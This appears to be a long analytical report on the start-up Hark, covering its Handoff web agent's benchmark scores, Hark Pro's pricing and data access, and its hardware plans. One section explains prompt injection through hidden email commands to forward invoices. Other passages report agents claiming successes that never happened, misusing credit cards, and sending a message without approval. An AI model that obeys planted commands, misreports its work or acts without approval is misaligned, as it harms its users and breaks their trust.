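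Most web agents already work in roughly this way. According to Microsoft, the model usually receives the current page as a screenshot or text and "predicts the next operation". OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, also issues mouse and keyboard commands in response to screenshots. Hark charges by the token too, which suggests that its model produces tokens like any other. The claim Mehta reported would fit most of Hark's competitors, though Hark may have built something more unusual, such as a separate part of the model that outputs screen positions directly.

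Training sets a good computer-use model apart. Training only on web text teaches a model a lot about restaurants but gives it little practice at ordering from them. Developers therefore train the model on recordings of people using websites, then let it attempt thousands of practice tasks and reinforce the sequences of actions that succeed. If Hark has an advantage, it probably comes from better or more numerous practice tasks, which outsiders cannot inspect.

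### Whose model Hark started from

AI developers usually pre-train a model first, then mid-train it on selected data, then post-train it. Hark is working in the reverse order. By August, it had done only post-training on the model behind Handoff, and it planned to do mid-training next and pre-training late in 2026.

Post-training starts from an existing model, so Hark almost certainly used one that somebody else had pre-trained. VentureBeat reported that Hark had not named that model or its training data. It was most likely an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because the leading American laboratories rarely release the weights of their best models. Other companies openly build on open-weight models. The announcement of *Holo3.1*, a competing computer-use model, states that the model belongs to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hark may also have used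 Qwen, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Hark's pre-training seems to have been delayed. In March Hark said that the Nvidia cluster it expected in April was for "multimodal pre-training", meaning pre-training on images and sound as well as text. In August pre-training was still some months away, and Hark does not appear to have announced its start by early December.

Hark says that starting with post-training lets it improve its data, training systems and techniques more quickly. That is sensible, because a failed post-training run may waste a few days on part of a cluster, while a failed pre-training run can waste months on all of it. This order also let Hark release a product in its first 18 months or so.

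In August, Hark had adapted a foundation model but had not yet made one. Handoff's results are evidence that Hark's engineers are good at training, but they also lend some support to Matt Rogers's warning about commoditised models, because Hark got them without pre-training its own model.

### The score on Online-Mind2Web

Hark's main evidence for Handoff is its score on Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley introduced the test in *An Illusion of Progress* (2025), which argued that earlier tests had made web agents look much better than they were. On one of those earlier tests, WebVoyager, an agent that only searched Google and clicked one link completed 51% of the tasks.

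Human judges found that OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks on the new test. Apart from Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, the recent agents in the study did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 that completed 30.7%.

Developers run their own agents and submit a recording of every step to the Ohio State NLP group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. The leaderboard requires agents to start from a specified website instead of Google. Recordings must leave out the agent's own account of what it did, because agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

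An AI judge called WebJudge grades the recordings first, and agrees with human judges about 85% of the time. Human reviewers then grade them again. The Ohio State group has outsourced that work to a company called Careerflow, which assigns several reviewers to each task and settles their disagreements in a separate check. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* gives the price as $3,500 for all 300 tasks, part of which goes to the Ohio State group. The fee does not depend on the score, although Careerflow relies on the companies it grades for repeat business.

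Not all of Hark's competitors have gone through this process. The table below adds scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, Steel's collection of published results (*Online-Mind2Web*), and Hark's own comparison, as reported by Enterprise DNA (2026).

| Agent or model | Score | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Blink (Nanite Foundry) | 100% | Careerflow's reviewers |
| Handoff (Hark) | 97.67% | Human reviewers |
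| Navigator n1.5 (Yutori) | 97.3% | Human reviewers |
| Browser Use | 97.0% | Its developer's own AI judge |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 92.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84.1% | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | 69.0% | Human reviewers |

Handoff completed one more task than Navigator, since 97.67% of 300 is 293 and 97.3% is 292. Handoff missed seven tasks of medium length (6 to 10 steps) and none of the easy or hard ones. Navigator missed five medium tasks and three hard ones, which take at least 11 steps. The order could easily change if both companies ran the test again, because 293 successes in 300 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 95% to 99%.

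Yutori, which launched in 2025 with $15 million, is also a much smaller company. Their nearly equal scores make it hard to argue that Hark's funding has given it a technical lead in web agents. Hark's claim to the "top-ever score" is also out of date, because Blink was reporting a perfect score by late November.

Press reports disagreed about which OpenAI model scored 92.8%, but OpenAI's own announcement gives that figure for GPT-5.4. Careerflow's leaderboard lists an agent called ACT-2, which runs on GPT-5.4, at only 57.3%. Steel gives the same score for an older agent called ACT-1, with identical results at all three difficulty levels, so somebody probably copied ACT-1's numbers into ACT-2's row.

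Handoff's five-point lead over GPT-5.4 is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5.4 worked from screenshots alone, while Handoff could also use the structure of each page. Steel notes that the raw data behind OpenAI's score is not public. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks, because its score matches neither 278 successes out of 300 (92.7%) nor 279 (93.0%).

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

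When several agents score between 97% and 100%, a test can no longer show which is best, because WebJudge's error alone is larger than the differences between their scores. Careerflow, which sells human evaluation as an alternative, says the AI judge's success rates are off by 6 to 10%. The Ohio State group puts the error at 3.8% with the judging model it recommends.

The tasks are also public. The Ohio State group asks developers not to train on them but cannot enforce this. There is no sign that Hark trained on them. But even a team that complies can run the test many times and fix whatever caused its failures, and its agent will then do better on these 300 tasks than on a new user's errands.

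The test excludes some of the hardest parts of the web because its creators removed tasks blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. This is fair to the agents, since a blocked task reveals little about their ability. But Hark's users will still want to buy things from websites that try to block bots.

The score also counts every failure equally, though a search that misses a cheaper lamp does little harm and a ticket for the wrong day could cost hundreds of dollars. In other tests, agents have misused credit cards while booking flights. At Handoff's rate of seven failures in 300, someone who gave it two errands a day would see one go wrong about every three weeks.

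### WebTailBench and Hark's internal test

Hark also reported that Handoff scored 68.6 on WebTailBench v2, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 72.3. Microsoft researchers designed the original WebTailBench around kinds of errands neglected in other tests, such as buying everything on a shopping list or comparing prices across several shops.

This result is probably a better guide to everyday use than the 97.67%, because scores on this test still have room to rise and a personal assistant will get many requests its developers did not expect. At a success rate of 68.6%, nearly one task in three fails. Hark deserves credit for publishing the result, though its press release mentioned only the test on which Handoff came first.

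Handoff came first on Hark's internal test with 83.2. This is the weakest evidence of the three because Hark chose the tasks and ran the comparison itself. A company's engineers are likely to pick tasks similar to the ones they trained the model on, which gives their agent an advantage even if nobody intends it. The test can still be useful to them, particularly if it resembles what customers ask for.

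Test results also depend on the harness, the software that shows a model the screen, stores its earlier steps and carries out its actions. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an extreme case from a different kind of test, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in a neutral one. Hark developed Handoff's model and harness together. A competing model running in a harness Hark set up may do worse than it would in its own maker's product.

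Hark says Handoff is faster than its competitors, but VentureBeat notes that Hark timed the other models in its own testing environment and that nobody has independently checked the results.

### Whether Handoff costs a tenth as much

Hark said it could offer Handoff at "less than 1/10th the token price" of comparable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AI companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Hark charged $2.37 per million output tokens. Digital Applied (2026) lists $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5, so the claim is correct for those two. But GPT-5.4 costs $15, about six times Hark's price. Handoff beat GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web but lost to GPT-5.5 on WebTailBench.

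Output is often a small part of what a web agent costs, because the agent reads a whole page before each click and then writes very little. OpenAI charges $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4, or $0.25 for text that the model has recently processed. Suppose an errand takes 20 steps. At each one the model reads 2,000 new tokens, rereads about 20,000 tokens of earlier steps at the lower price, and writes 200:

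- New input: 40,000 tokens, $0.10
- Repeated input: 400,000 tokens, $0.10
- Output: 4,000 tokens, $0.06

Output makes up less than a quarter of the $0.26 total. Input prices and the amount of earlier text the agent has to reprocess affect the total more.

Even a full set of token prices would not show what an errand costs, because agents differ widely in how many tokens they use. Researchers at Princeton University ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses. It completed 36.67% of the tasks for a total of $246 in SeeAct, and 40% for a total of $1,577 in Browser Use.

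A fair comparison divides total cost by the number of tasks that succeeded. SeeAct completed 110 tasks at about $2.24 each, and Browser Use completed 120 at about $13.14 each. Both used the same model at the same token prices, yet a completed task cost almost six times as much with Browser Use. If Handoff needed six times as many tokens as a competitor but its tokens cost a tenth as much, it would be only about 40% cheaper per attempt.

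SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* makes the same argument about AI models in general, calling cost per task the "true north star metric" for pricing. An OpenAI customer said GPT-5.4 used about 70% fewer tokens than earlier computer-use models on property-tax websites. A model that efficient would cost slightly less per attempt even at three times the price per token.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. If an attempt costs 10 cents and half succeed, each finished task costs 20 cents, not counting the time someone spends noticing and fixing the failures. For a busy person, ten minutes spent correcting an order is worth far more than any likely saving on tokens.

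Microsoft researchers tried to reduce the cost differently, by having an agent write a small program for each web task. A user can rerun the program without the agent choosing every click. Writing one with GPT-5.4 cost $2.37 on average (coincidentally the same figure as Hark's token price). That is expensive for a single dinner order, but about 5 cents each over 50 identical orders. The program may stop working when the website changes, whereas an agent like Handoff can look at the new page and adapt.

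For now, Handoff's low price probably matters more to Hark than to its users. Wong reported that Hark Pro is free, with a paid subscription for people who want to use it more. Every errand for a free user costs Hark money, so a cheap model lets it support more free users before it has to raise prices or find new investors.

### Newer competitors

Hark's comparison was already out of date in August. According to VentureBeat, the comparison left out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5, newer models that had recently improved at using computers. The oldest model it included was Google's Gemini 2.5.

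A month later, after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Furze (2026) judged in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use had "for the most part, been solved". Furze, an education consultant, based this on a few simple jobs done mostly while writing the article. The article is therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail on difficult errands, but it does show that people could by then buy a working computer-use agent from either of the two largest AI start-ups. Both companies have updated their models again since September, and no public test seems to compare Handoff with the versions available in December.

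The larger companies' agents can also do more than browse. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary desktop programs, GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of tasks in March, compared with 72.4% for people. Hark has no comparable result because Handoff works only in a browser.

Google also has the advantage of making the browser most people use. Enterprise DNA reported in August that Google's assistant, Gemini Spark, could take control of a Chrome session where the user was already logged in. Handoff works on a separate computer, so its users must first connect their accounts to Hark.

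## Hark Pro, the first product, and the access it needs

On 6 October 2026 Hark released Hark Pro, an assistant that uses Handoff to carry out errands, on the web, iPhones and Android phones. It added a Mac version by the end of the month.

Hark Pro came out slightly late, two weeks after the September equinox. Hark had promised it for the summer in May and again in August. The delay was short for software but badly timed. Muse, Meta's personal assistant, had come out in mid-September and was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks later, according to *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026). An August release would have given Hark a few weeks without that competitor.

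### What Hark Pro does

Chowdhury demonstrated Hark Pro to Gizmodo's reviewer, Wong, on a video call. A text box, which Hark calls the "composer", sits in the middle of the home screen over a calm background such as a bank of clouds. Although Chowdhury has criticised chatbots for making people type, Wong found that Hark Pro was still mostly a box to type in. The new ideas are in the features around that box.

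A stack of cards on the left side of the screen suggests things to do. Once a user has connected an email account and other services, Hark's software searches them for anything that needs attention. A card might show that a colleague is waiting for an approval, or offer to check the user in for a flight or send receipts to Ramp, a service for claiming expenses. The left side also has panels, small windows of information that Hark Pro chooses based on what it has stored about the user's habits and tastes.

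For anything else, the user types a request, and Handoff carries it out on its cloud computer. The user can do other things in the meantime.

Hark also wants the assistant to anticipate users' needs. In an example from its press release, a user asks for a cinema ticket. Hark Pro finds good seats, looks into parking, offers to reserve a space in the nearest garage and sends the entry code, with each step timed for when the user needs it. Wong could not confirm that it can do this. To do so, it would have to keep track of a plan for hours and correctly infer that the user was going by car.

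The product seems narrower than the one Hark described in March, which was also supposed to work through speech and vision. Chowdhury typed his requests in the demonstration.

### What it costs

Hark Pro is free up to a limit. A subscription costs $20 a month for twice as much use or $100 a month for ten times as much.

If both multiples refer to the free allowance, each plan costs $10 per allowance, so heavy users get no discount. That makes sense for a company whose costs rise with every errand. At that price, someone who uses the whole free allowance gets $10 worth of service a month, and a million such people would get $120 million worth a year. Hark's costs are presumably lower than its prices, and most people won't reach the limit, but a popular free assistant could still use up a noticeable part of the $700 million.

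A million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year. No user count, app ranking or revenue figure for Hark Pro appears to be public, so nobody outside Hark can tell how close it is to that.

### What early users found

In the Gizmodo demonstration, Chowdhury asked for a Filet-O-Fish from McDonald's, delivered by DoorDash. Handoff clicked through the website for several minutes until he only had to confirm the payment. Wong pointed out that he could have ordered it faster himself in the DoorDash app. Chowdhury replied that he had spent those minutes talking to Wong while the agent worked.

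Chowdhury is right that the user's time matters more than the agent's, but the user also loses time when the agent fails. The table uses Handoff's two published success rates, 97.67% on Online-Mind2Web and 68.6% on WebTailBench. Its times are assumptions, including three minutes to undo a failed errand before the user does it by hand.

| User's time | Ordering dinner | Finding a dentist |
|---|---|---|
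| Doing it by hand | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Writing the request and checking the result | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Average with the agent, 97.67% success | 47 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Average with the agent, 68.6% success | 2 minutes 14 seconds | About 12 minutes |

At the lower success rate, the agent wastes a little of the user's time ordering dinner but saves about 18 minutes finding a dentist. Chowdhury, who raised the dentist example, wanted one who was nearby, accepted his insurance and had free appointments, which could mean looking through ten bad websites. Wong agreed that an agent would be useful for that. Hark may have chosen a poor errand for its demonstration, though ordering food is easier to show on a short call.

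The most favourable independent report is Caplan's (2026) newsletter article *How I'm Using AI Agents*, published 18 days after the release. He was testing twelve agents and named Hark one of three early favourites, along with OpenAI's Dots and the email agent Slashy. He praised Hark's "standout design" and found it reliable for shopping and reservations. Hark planned a complicated trip for him and booked the train on Amtrak's website, which he called clunky.

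Caplan used his own accounts for real errands, so his report is better evidence than a company demonstration. He does not seem to gain anything by recommending Hark, because his links to it contain no referral codes, while his links to Slashy and another agent, Town, do. However, he called his impressions early and did not count how many errands succeeded. He also wrote that he used Dots several times a day, but did not say how often he used Hark.

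Vargas (2026), in the short article *Hark’s free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands*, described the Mac version as free help with everyday errands. He advised readers to look closely at the account permissions and regional limits on the memory feature. Nobody seems to have published a review of Hark Pro based on a month or more of use.

Both Wong and Caplan liked the design, and Wong thought the cards and notifications looked almost like Apple's work. So far, reviewers have given Hark more credit for its design, which Chowdhury leads, than for its models.

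### Competing assistants

Hark Pro entered a crowded market. Siegler, an investor and blogger, credits the start-up Instinct with setting off the current wave of personal assistants. Anthropic joined on 23 October with Claude Duet. The table compares Hark Pro with four other assistants, using the prices Caplan listed in October.

| Assistant | Price | Main way of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Pro | Free, or $20 or $100 a month for more use | Its own app, with cards and panels |
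| Muse (Meta) | Free to start | Its own app, with a feed of suggestions |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Needs a ChatGPT plan from $100 a month | ChatGPT, in one continuing conversation |
| Instinct (start-up) | Free to start | Text messages, iMessage or WhatsApp |
| Thine (start-up) | Free, or $15 a month for more features | One continuing conversation |

Hark is much cheaper to try than Dots, but Muse and Instinct are also free at first, and Thine costs $10 a month on an annual plan. Prices in this market can fall quickly. Perplexity, an AI search company, at first limited its Mac agent to subscribers paying $200 a month. According to Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users*, it opened the agent to everyone about a month later, with limits that depend on the user's plan.

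The features overlap even more than the prices. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* describes a feature that offered cards based on a user's chats and calendar in September 2025, a year before Hark. Those cards mostly contained information, whereas Hark's also offer to act on it, but by late 2026 other assistants did that too. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) describes how Instinct watched flight prices, claimed missing points from airlines, collected insurance quotes and built an interactive wedding invitation.

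Siegler's argument for these products supports Hark's idea. He thinks most people do not know what to ask an assistant that can do almost anything, so they try one errand and stop. An assistant that makes suggestions solves this, provided it does not annoy or unsettle them. Hark's cards make suggestions, as he recommends. But he was praising Muse and Dots, and he named GrokBot and Copilot as the apps climbing the App Store behind Muse.

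Caplan also noticed that most agents can switch between models from different companies, which he compared to travel agents who can book any airline. This gives a start-up another reason to rent models, since it can switch to a better or cheaper one as soon as it comes out. Caplan's article contains no sign of a large difference in quality between those agents and Hark.

### What the assistant must see and do

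Each part of Hark Pro needs its own kind of access:

- The cards need to read email and other connected services, since they cannot remind someone about an unanswered message without seeing it.
- The panels need a lasting record of what the user does and likes.
- Errands need a way into the user's accounts on shopping and travel sites, along with details such as a home address and a way to pay.

Reading and acting are separate permissions on many services. For example, an email provider can usually give an app a digital key that lets it read a user's messages but not send any, and the user can cancel the key later. Most shops offer nothing similar, so an agent that logs in through a browser can normally do whatever the customer can, including changing the delivery address. If the user sets a $20 spending limit, Hark's software has to enforce it because the shop will not.

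Email needs particular care because most websites let people reset a forgotten password through it. Anyone who controls an inbox can get into many other accounts, even ones the user never connected.

Some large competitors already have much of this information. Siegler was therefore surprised that Google had not released such an assistant first, and he says Apple is in a similar position because of the iPhone. Apple's *Use Siri to find information and get things done on Mac* describes a test version of Siri that can use personal information and what is on the screen. Meta has users' data but also a poor reputation for privacy, and Siegler writes that it gave Muse extra security features for that reason.

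### Mistaken purchases and messages

In Chowdhury's demonstration, Handoff stopped before paying. That pause is the most important protection against a wrong order, but it works only if the user reads the final screen. Someone who has approved fifty correct orders may not notice that the next is for Thursday instead of Tuesday.

Actions other than payments also need approval. Instinct sent a reply to a public-relations representative without Bhatia's approval while he was still working on it. No harm came of it, and he then told Instinct to always ask first. That instruction helps, but a model can fail to follow it. A stronger protection is ordinary software that blocks the "send" or "pay" button until the user presses a separate one. One demonstration cannot show which method Hark uses.

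An assistant that asks for approval more often is safer but less useful. If Hark Pro needed approval for every click, ordering food would be just as easy without it. A reasonable compromise is to ask before any step that costs money, sends a message or is hard to undo.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

An agent can also do the wrong thing because a stranger tells it to. The model receives the user's request together with the text of a page or email, and it cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from the other text. Attackers exploit this by putting commands for AI assistants into ordinary-looking text, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker might send the user an email containing a command, in white letters on a white background, to forward the user's invoices. The user would not see the command, but the model would process it like the rest of the message.

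This is most dangerous when an assistant can read private information, take in text from strangers and send something out. Hark Pro needs all three abilities for the errands Hark advertises. Developers can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by training models to ignore such commands, filtering out suspicious text and limiting each errand to the accounts it needs.

Requiring confirmation before payment would stop many attempts to steal money this way, but not attacks that only copy information. Handoff's agent works on a separate cloud computer, which protects the files on the user's own machine but not the email and shopping accounts the user has connected.

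### Stored data

Wong reported that Hark promised never to sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users can delete their data at any time. The promise about advertisers is especially useful because a free assistant that reads email could otherwise earn a lot from targeted advertising. These promises would not prevent data theft, and a promise not to sell data does not rule out training models on it.

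Bhatia, citing other reports, writes that disconnecting Gmail from Instinct does not delete the emails it has already stored, so users have to request deletion separately. If any assistant with a memory reads an email about a medical appointment and notes that the user has diabetes, deleting the email does not necessarily delete the note.

Vargas noted that memory also works differently depending on where the user lives. This may be because privacy laws vary between countries. Users in places where memory is restricted have less stored information to worry about, but they also get a weaker product, because the panels depend on what Hark Pro remembers.

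Some competitors keep more of the work on the user's computer. T3's *Gemini Spark AI is now on Mac* reports that Google's agent can sort files and turn invoices into a spreadsheet, and that Google limits it to folders the user has shared. Perplexity's agent can now run entirely on a Mac, but AppleInsider's *Perplexity Computer can run completely local on Mac, with a big caveat* (2026) reports that doing so requires 36 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. Hark's cloud computer works with a cheap phone and can keep working after the user closes a laptop, but the user has to trust Hark's servers.

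### Information about other people

When a user connects an inbox, Hark gains access to messages from friends, relatives and colleagues who may never have heard of the company. Meeting notes raise the same problem. Caplan found Thine and Dots much more useful after he gave them transcripts of his meetings, because they could remind him of what he had promised, but the transcripts presumably also recorded what everyone else said.

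Connecting a work account also involves the employer's interests. A card about an approval a colleague is waiting for might reveal a contract or a salary, which the employee may have no right to share with an outside company. Employers can block such connections on accounts they manage, but not on a personal account to which someone forwards work messages.

Requiring confirmation before payment doesn't address this, and a user's ability to delete data helps a friend only if the user thinks to use it. In the European Union, people can ask a company directly to delete information about them, but they first have to find out that the company has it.

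## Whether personal AI needs its own device

Hark Pro runs on the phones and computers people already own. Hark still plans to make devices, and its claim to be building "the next computing platform" depends on them.

### What Hark has said about its devices

Adcock told Bloomberg that he plans a "family" of devices, some to carry and some for the home, that would be "distinct from existing handsets, wearables and smart glasses", according to PYMNTS's *Hark Raises $700 Million For AI Hardware Development*. He wants people to feel that a day without one is "a day of lost information".

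Chowdhury has told TechCrunch that he is uncomfortable with camera pins. When Hark launched, he said technology should not "create a barrier between our senses and the world around us", which seems to rule out headsets too. Together the two men have ruled out nearly every kind of device on sale, and they have not said what they will make instead.

Hark's job advertisements are more revealing:

- **Power:** Hark's *Hardware Engineer, Power* is for work on "next-generation portable devices" with rechargeable lithium batteries.
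- **Connection:** Hark's *RF Hardware Engineer* covers mobile, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS radios, and approval by carriers such as AT&T. A device with its own mobile connection would not need a phone nearby.
- **Sound:** Hark's *Acoustic Integration Engineer* would start on the speakers and microphones of "our first product".
- **Touch and movement:** Hark's *Haptics Firmware Engineer* would write software for vibration and motors. Most portable gadgets vibrate, but "motion control" could also mean that part of a device moves.

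The first product therefore very probably listens and talks, and at least one device is portable. A camera is likely, since Hark has said its hardware will see, and its *Product Design Engineer* job ad lists experience with cameras and displays as a bonus. Companies often advertise for skills they need only on later products, so none of this is certain.

Stock Analysis lists Hark's hardware for release in 2027, but Hark does not appear to have confirmed that. Hark's undated *Global Supply Chain Manager* job posting describes a company still choosing suppliers, with "the product, supply base, and processes" all developing at once. Moving from that stage to mass production commonly takes a year or more, so 2027 is plausible but would leave little room for mistakes.

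### The argument for a new device

People who want to replace or supplement the phone usually argue along these lines:

1. An assistant is more useful when it knows what is happening around its user.
2. People will not keep typing that information in, so the assistant has to collect it by itself.
3. A phone spends most of the day in a pocket or bag, where it sees nothing and hears badly.
4. Apple and Google limit what another company's assistant can do on their phones.
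5. So a company that wants to make the best assistant has to make its own device.

Popa (2026), in *Nothing’s first AI device ships in December as a tool for work*, reported that Carl Pei, chief executive of the phone maker Nothing, sees a "context gap" in office work because AI models are capable but know little about a person's day. Workers copy emails and calendars into a chat box, and they lose ideas that come up in conversation. The venture firm a16z argues that most people are too lazy to describe their day to ChatGPT every night. It wants AI to gather context in the background and move around with its user.

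But much of a person's day already exists in digital form. Hark Pro can find a flight, an unpaid bill or a colleague's request in an inbox without any audio. PYMNTS's own consumer research found that people are adopting AI mainly for everyday jobs like summarising emails, drafting messages and organising schedules, none of which needs a camera. A new device adds what people say and see but never write down. This could be valuable when someone agrees to a date over lunch and then forgets it, but the gap is much smaller than the argument suggests.

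A phone in a pocket limits what an AI assistant can see and hear. Its owner can take it out to show the assistant a broken boiler, but will not hold it up all day. Earbuds and watches solve part of this by putting microphones outside the pocket while the phone does the heavy computing. All-day video requires a wearable camera. A 9to5Google reviewer liked having a camera on a pin because it was always ready, but found pictures from such cameras disappointing compared with a phone's. Picture quality matters less when an AI model only has to recognise the boiler.

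If Hark's portable device really is unlike existing wearables, people may carry it in a pocket or bag, where it will pick up no more of its surroundings than a phone does. They could put it on a table during a meeting, but they can do that with a phone too.

The limits on phone software also matter. On an iPhone, one company's app generally cannot read another app's screen or press its buttons, while Apple's own Siri has much deeper access. Android is somewhat more open. Apple's limits may loosen, because in 2025 the European Commission ordered it to make several iPhone features work with other companies' devices.

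A separate device doesn't remove those limits, because the user's messages, photos and apps stay on the phone. A Hark device would have even less access to an iPhone than an app does. Handoff already avoids part of the problem by using websites from the cloud, which it can do whether the request comes from a phone or a new device. Hark therefore has a better case for building a device to improve sensing than to complete more tasks.

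Curry's argument that people already own a capable phone is strongest here. Forrester's *Humane’s “Ai Pin” Is An Engineering Feat* put smartphone ownership at 95% of online American consumers, compared with 26% for smartwatches, which had been on sale for about a decade. A new device must be good enough for people to buy, charge and carry it in addition to their phone, at least at first.

### Why Humane and Rabbit failed

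Two start-ups tested this idea in 2024. Humane's AI Pin was a square that attached to clothing with a magnet, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the user's palm. Rabbit's R1 was an orange box with a small screen, a camera and a scroll wheel, and was supposed to operate apps for its owner.

| | Humane AI Pin | Rabbit R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $699, plus $24 a month | $199, no subscription |
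| Units sold | About 10,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Use after launch | About 7,000 still with customers by August 2024 | About 5,000 in use at a time in autumn 2024 |
| Outcome | Stopped working in February 2025 | Rabbit kept it running and released new software in 2025 |

According to internal documents that The Verge saw in August 2024, Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year, but its sales came to about $9 million, and for part of that summer customers returned more pins than they bought. HP took over most of Humane's business but not the pins, and Humane switched off the servers they depended on, leaving early buyers with a $699 device that could do almost nothing.

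Some of the complaints were about the AI models. The pin was slow to answer and often wrong. The R1 worked with only four outside services at launch, although Rabbit had advertised a model that could learn to use any app. Models have improved a lot since then, and Handoff and its competitors can now do most of what Rabbit promised, at least in a browser.

The pin's other faults had nothing to do with its models, so a model released in 2026 would not fix them. The pin overheated, its battery ran down quickly, and its projected text was hard to read in daylight. It had its own phone number and did not work with the owner's apps. The Hard Copy also objected that people do not normally wear pins on their shirts, and that buyers had to give up their apps and use the music service Tidal.

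Rabbit's case is more worrying for Hark. Soon after the R1 went on sale, a writer for Android Authority got its software running on an ordinary Android phone. Even if the R1's model had worked perfectly, a phone could have done nearly everything the R1 did. Better models also make phones more useful, so they help the maker of a separate device only if that device gives the model something a phone cannot.

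The best reason to think Hark could succeed where Humane failed is probably that models have improved. In 2024 a model could do little with eight hours of sound and video, so extra microphones and cameras were almost useless. They are more useful to a model that can follow a long conversation and remember it weeks later. However, this argument supports only devices that record a lot.

### What people have bought

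Meta's smart glasses have come closest to success. The seven million pairs sold in 2025 were about 700 times Humane's total, but phone makers sold roughly 170 phones for every pair. Gizmodo called the glasses "modestly successful though controversial".

The market for AI glasses is growing. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) reported in January that makers were shipping around 10 million pairs a year, and that Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, expected the rate to reach 100 million in 2026 or 2027, or one pair for every twelve phones shipped. His forecast is likely to be generous, because Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses and a tenfold rise in two years would be extraordinary for any gadget.

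Meta's design avoids several of Humane's mistakes. People already wear sunglasses, so buyers don't need a new habit. The glasses connect to a phone instead of trying to replace it, and they are useful as headphones and a camera even to someone who never talks to the AI. Because nobody outside Meta knows how many buyers mainly wanted a hands-free camera, the sales figures are weak evidence of demand for an AI device.

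Single-purpose gadgets have also sold well. Plaud, which makes small recorders that transcribe and summarise meetings, says it has sold more than a million. Pei is aiming at a similar market. He thinks new technology succeeds at work first, as computers did through spreadsheets and mobile phones did through car phones for dealmakers, and he criticised the industry for "hunting for its iPhone moment". Pei was promoting his own product, but sales so far support his view more than that of Adcock, who wants ordinary people to depend on a general-purpose device.

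### What the larger companies are planning

Hark is unlikely to be the first to launch a personal AI device. OpenAI paid $6.5 billion in 2025 for the hardware company of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, more than Hark's valuation. In January 2026 an OpenAI executive told Axios that the company would most likely have a device to show late in the year. By August, reports suggested a 2027 launch. *OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a... Squirming AI Robot?* (Barr, 2026) described a Bloomberg report of a doughnut-shaped speaker with moving parts, about the size of a hockey puck. *OpenAI’s ‘Doughnut-Shaped’ AI Speaker Could Launch in 2027* (Gonzales, 2026) gave the rumoured price as $300 to $400.

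OpenAI has not confirmed the speaker, but its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in July that it was making several devices, according to The News International's *OpenAI confirms to launch ChatGPT devices* (2026). He has since called clicking and typing "a phase", which is close to Chowdhury's complaint about chatbots. Like Hark, OpenAI is planning a family of devices, probably including one for the home, with a famous former Apple designer. It also has hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users.

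Apple is suing OpenAI over trade secrets. OpenAI has replied that it has no interest in other companies' secrets (Fortune, 2026). Hark also employs former Apple designers and engineers, so it could face a similar claim, though none has become public.

Apple's plans are less clear. In January, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Apple was developing a screenless pin the size of its AirTag tracker, with cameras, a microphone and a speaker, for release as early as 2027. Curry wrote in March that Apple had reportedly paused other wearables to focus on smart glasses, which might come out that year. In June, Nusca (2026) reported that the glasses might not arrive until 2027.

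Google announced in May 2025 that the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster would sell glasses using its Android XR software, according to Fast Company Middle East (2025). Google and Amazon already sell speakers with AI assistants, so Hark's home device will have established competitors. Amazon has also bought Bee, a start-up that made a wristband that records and summarises its wearer's conversations. *Auris I*, an engineer's account of building an AI pin as a hobby, mentions the purchase as one of many such deals (Perone, 2026).

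The phone maker Nothing will launch its new device on 8 December, according to Henderson (2026), in *Nothing's new device to launch 8 December, but what is it?*. Pei has said only that it has no new screen and "couldn't have been an app". Schenck (2026), in *Nothing teases a mysterious ‘AI-native product’ launch for next month*, saw hints of a note-taker or recorder. The launch should be an early test of whether people will buy a screenless AI gadget now that the models are better, although Nothing already has a phone business and tens of millions of devices in use.

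The delays at OpenAI and Apple give Hark more time. They also suggest that the problem is hard even for companies with far more money and people.

### What a device would cost Hark

A hardware company spends most of its money before it sells anything. It pays engineers for a year or two, then builds several rounds of prototypes to find faults. It buys moulds for the case (tooling) and test equipment for the factory. Regulators and phone networks have to approve the radios. Then the company orders parts for the first production run, usually without knowing how many people will buy the product.

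Here is a rough budget for one Hark device. All the figures are assumptions:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 50 engineers for two years, at $400,000 a year each with overheads | $40 million |
| Prototypes, tooling, factory tests and certification | $15 million |
| Marketing and setting up sales and support | $50 million |
| 500,000 devices at $150 each | $75 million |
| Total | $180 million |

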